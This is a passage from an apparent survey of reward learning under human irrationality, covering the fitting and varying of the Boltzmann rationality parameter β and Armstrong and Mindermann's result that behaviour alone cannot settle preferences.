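The simplest repair keeps the Boltzmann rule but measures β instead of assuming it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) first give people a goal with known rewards. The robot finds the β that best explains how well they pursue it, separately for demonstrations, comparisons and decisions about when to stop the robot, then uses these values to infer unknown rewards. Because the reward gaps are known in the first stage, the robot can estimate β itself and not just the product β ×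 gap.

In simulations with Boltzmann-rational people, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, as in the calculation about asking. The true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any β if a person never makes mistakes, but the model's probability of a mistake under that reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to underestimate β if they can't measure it.

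This advice applies when the learner chooses from a fixed list of possible rewards, as in the simulations. It is riskier when the learner must also infer the size of the reward from the choices. Halving the assumed β doubles the inferred gap, and an assistant that compares the gap with the price of A would then overpay.

The fitted β also changes which feedback a robot should ask for. In the simulations, comparisons between two paths were more informative at low values of β and demonstrations at high ones. A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because it is a choice among all possible paths, but a very noisy person will probably demonstrate a path that reveals little. With comparisons, the robot can pick two paths so that the person's choice between them is informative.

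Fitting β was less successful with biased people. It helped with short-sightedness and with a tendency to care only about the most intense moments, but not with optimism. Even where it helped, a robot given the true bias often did far better. A lower β lowers the robot's confidence in a misleading conclusion but doesn't correct it. In the two-reward example, with a β of 0.1, each trip to the near reward would still count as evidence against the far one, by a factor of 1.2 instead of 15.

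Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method with seven people, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of paths. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the difficult demonstrations but made little difference for the easy comparisons. It helped most when the robot chose what to ask. The study's main limitations are its small size and its use of assigned goals, since people may be more or less careful with those than with their own.

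### Lowering β for doubtful answers

A single β for all comparisons can't distinguish a careful answer from a careless one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have an AI judge estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced an annotator's choice. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is the threshold at which β is one half and k sets how sharply it falls. If the judge sees no sign of bias, β is close to 1. If bias seems very likely, β is close to 0 and the answer hardly counts.

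One of their examples is the Linda problem, from a 1983 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about a woman with a history of political activism and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because it is a special case of the first. The judge uses both the question and the answer, so it can keep β high for annotators who answer correctly.

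Suppose three annotators fall for the trap and one doesn't. If everyone has the same positive β, the reward model scores the biased answer higher. For ranking the answers, β works like a number of votes, so with separate values the correct answer scores higher if its β is more than three times that of the biased answers. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 would be enough, since 3 × 0.2 is only 0.6.

Horter and colleagues tested this on a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They made the labels themselves by marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases. These are the shares of unbiased answers that a language model gave after training:

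| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Same β for every label | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

Before this training, the same model gave the unbiased answer 42 percent of the time. The researchers also tried several other fixed values of β, as well as random ones, with three biased labels for each unbiased one. All of them failed about as badly, which the vote calculation predicts for fixed values.

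The improvement depended on the judge's accuracy. It was more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge identified with at least 85 percent accuracy, and at most 1 point for the four biases where the judge did little better than chance. The researchers also corrected the judge, using 20 labeled examples of each bias to detect where its verdicts were systematically backwards and then reversing them.

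The researchers used the right answers to these questions to choose k and t and to measure success, but most comparisons of AI responses have no right answer. If an annotator prefers a short reply to a thorough one, a judge may call this a bias towards easy reading when the annotator really wants short replies. Horter and colleagues recognize the risk of paternalism, and defend the method by saying it applies only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. Because their annotators were simulated, the study also doesn't measure how often real annotators make these errors, or whether a judge could recognize them in ordinary conversations.

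A robot can ask people to attend to a specific feature of a task instead of guessing what they attended to. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. Suppose someone has taught a robot to carry coffee but paid little attention to how close the robot comes to people. The robot shows the teacher two paths that differ in their distance from people and asks the teacher to focus on that distance. It then sets β to zero for all other features when it interprets the answer.

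The robot also starts from corrected beliefs, which discard what the demonstrations seemed to show about the neglected features. In simulations with few questions, they improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 percent. In a study with real users, the corrected beliefs and the request to focus each helped significantly, and combining them helped more. But setting β to zero assumes that people can ignore everything else. If someone rejects a path because it tilts the cup, the robot will attribute their answer to the distance from people.

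### People who are still learning what they like

Someone who has just subscribed to a film service may try many genres before settling on thrillers. Their early choices vary because they don't yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, model this by having the person follow the Boltzmann rule with estimated rewards instead of true ones. The estimates improve with experience, so the person's choices can become more consistent even though β, which sets the noise level, stays the same.

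If the estimates approach the true rewards fast enough, the assistant can infer those rewards by calculating how often the person has picked each option since the beginning and applying the Boltzmann rule in reverse. Suppose a viewer splits their first 20 choices evenly between thrillers and comedies, then picks thrillers 75 percent of the time. After 100 choices, thrillers will make up about 70 percent of the total, and with β = 1 the assistant infers a reward gap of 0.85. After 1,000 choices, the share is 74.5 percent and the inferred gap is 1.07, close to the true value of 1.10. The average error provably shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

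They also study the case where they assume only that a person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. Such a person may soon pick A every time, whether A is slightly or much better than B. An assistant can then learn which option is best just by copying the person's latest choice, but no method can reliably learn the rest of the reward function.

This work is entirely theoretical. It assumes that the assistant knows β and that the person's tastes stay the same while they learn. In a real record, a viewer who discovers they have always liked thrillers looks the same as one who has grown to like them, or one who settled on thrillers too early to find out that they would have liked documentaries more.

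### Learning the bias from data

All these repairs start from the Boltzmann rule. A more ambitious approach lets a neural network learn how a person turns goals into actions, whatever biases they have. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated demonstrators in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their network simultaneously learned the reward function and a planner, a procedure that turns a reward function into behavior.

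Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias did. But the learned planner was only approximate, and using it in place of an exact planner reduced accuracy much more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues attributed the small benefit to this weakness, and concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine data with what people already know about human biases. Better networks might make the method more useful, since knowing the bias exactly helped a great deal in the simulations by Chan and colleagues.

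### What behavior alone can't settle

Even a perfect network would face a more basic problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function. The proof takes one line: for any behavior, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. The assistant's familiar record of 75 picks of A and 25 of B could come from any of these people:

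| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| A more than B, by 1.10 | Boltzmann rule with β = 1 |
| B more than A, by 1.10 | Boltzmann rule with β = −1, which favors the worse option |
| A and B equally | Picks A 75 percent of the time out of habit |

More observations don't help, because the proof already assumes that the assistant can predict what the person will do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show how much an assistant could lose if it assumes nothing about how people plan. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which it would lose at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

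When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running such a program produces the person's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. A planner that ignores rewards and just repeats the behavior comes close to this minimum, and so does a reward function that gives a point for whatever the person does. A realistic description of someone's values and biases has to contain more, so it will probably be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a person who wants the opposite but always works against their own wishes. This description produces the same behavior, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs. These arguments are partly informal, because program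 length depends on the programming language, but they make it doubtful that simplicity alone could pick out the right description.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about values or planning that it can't get from observation. A natural reply is that modest assumptions are enough, since hardly anyone believes people systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. This reply is strong against the most extreme cases, because assuming that people tend to choose what is better for them lets us reject the second person in the table. Hong and colleagues' bound also shows that a learner doesn't need a perfect model, as long as the person is close to the assumed one. This may be a reasonable assumption for the Lunar Lander players, because everyone agrees they wanted to land on the pad.

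Modest assumptions can still conflict. When a person takes a near reward and leaves a far one, the choice implies that they care little about the far reward if they are roughly rational, but it isn't evidence either way if they look only a few steps ahead. Both assumptions are reasonable. An assistant could test them by moving the far reward closer. If the person then takes it, they do value it, and short-sightedness becomes a plausible explanation for the earlier choice, though they may also have seen the far reward and not wanted to walk to it.

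In that case, taking the near reward was right for them. The short-sighted person and the person who dislikes walking could behave identically at every distance, so a learner needs a further assumption about what counts as a mistake. One possible definition, which Nielsen and Rehbeck used for lottery choices, is that a choice is a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it after understanding what it implies. An assistant using this definition has to tell the person about the far reward and ask whether they stand by their choice, because watching more trips wouldn't reveal the answer.
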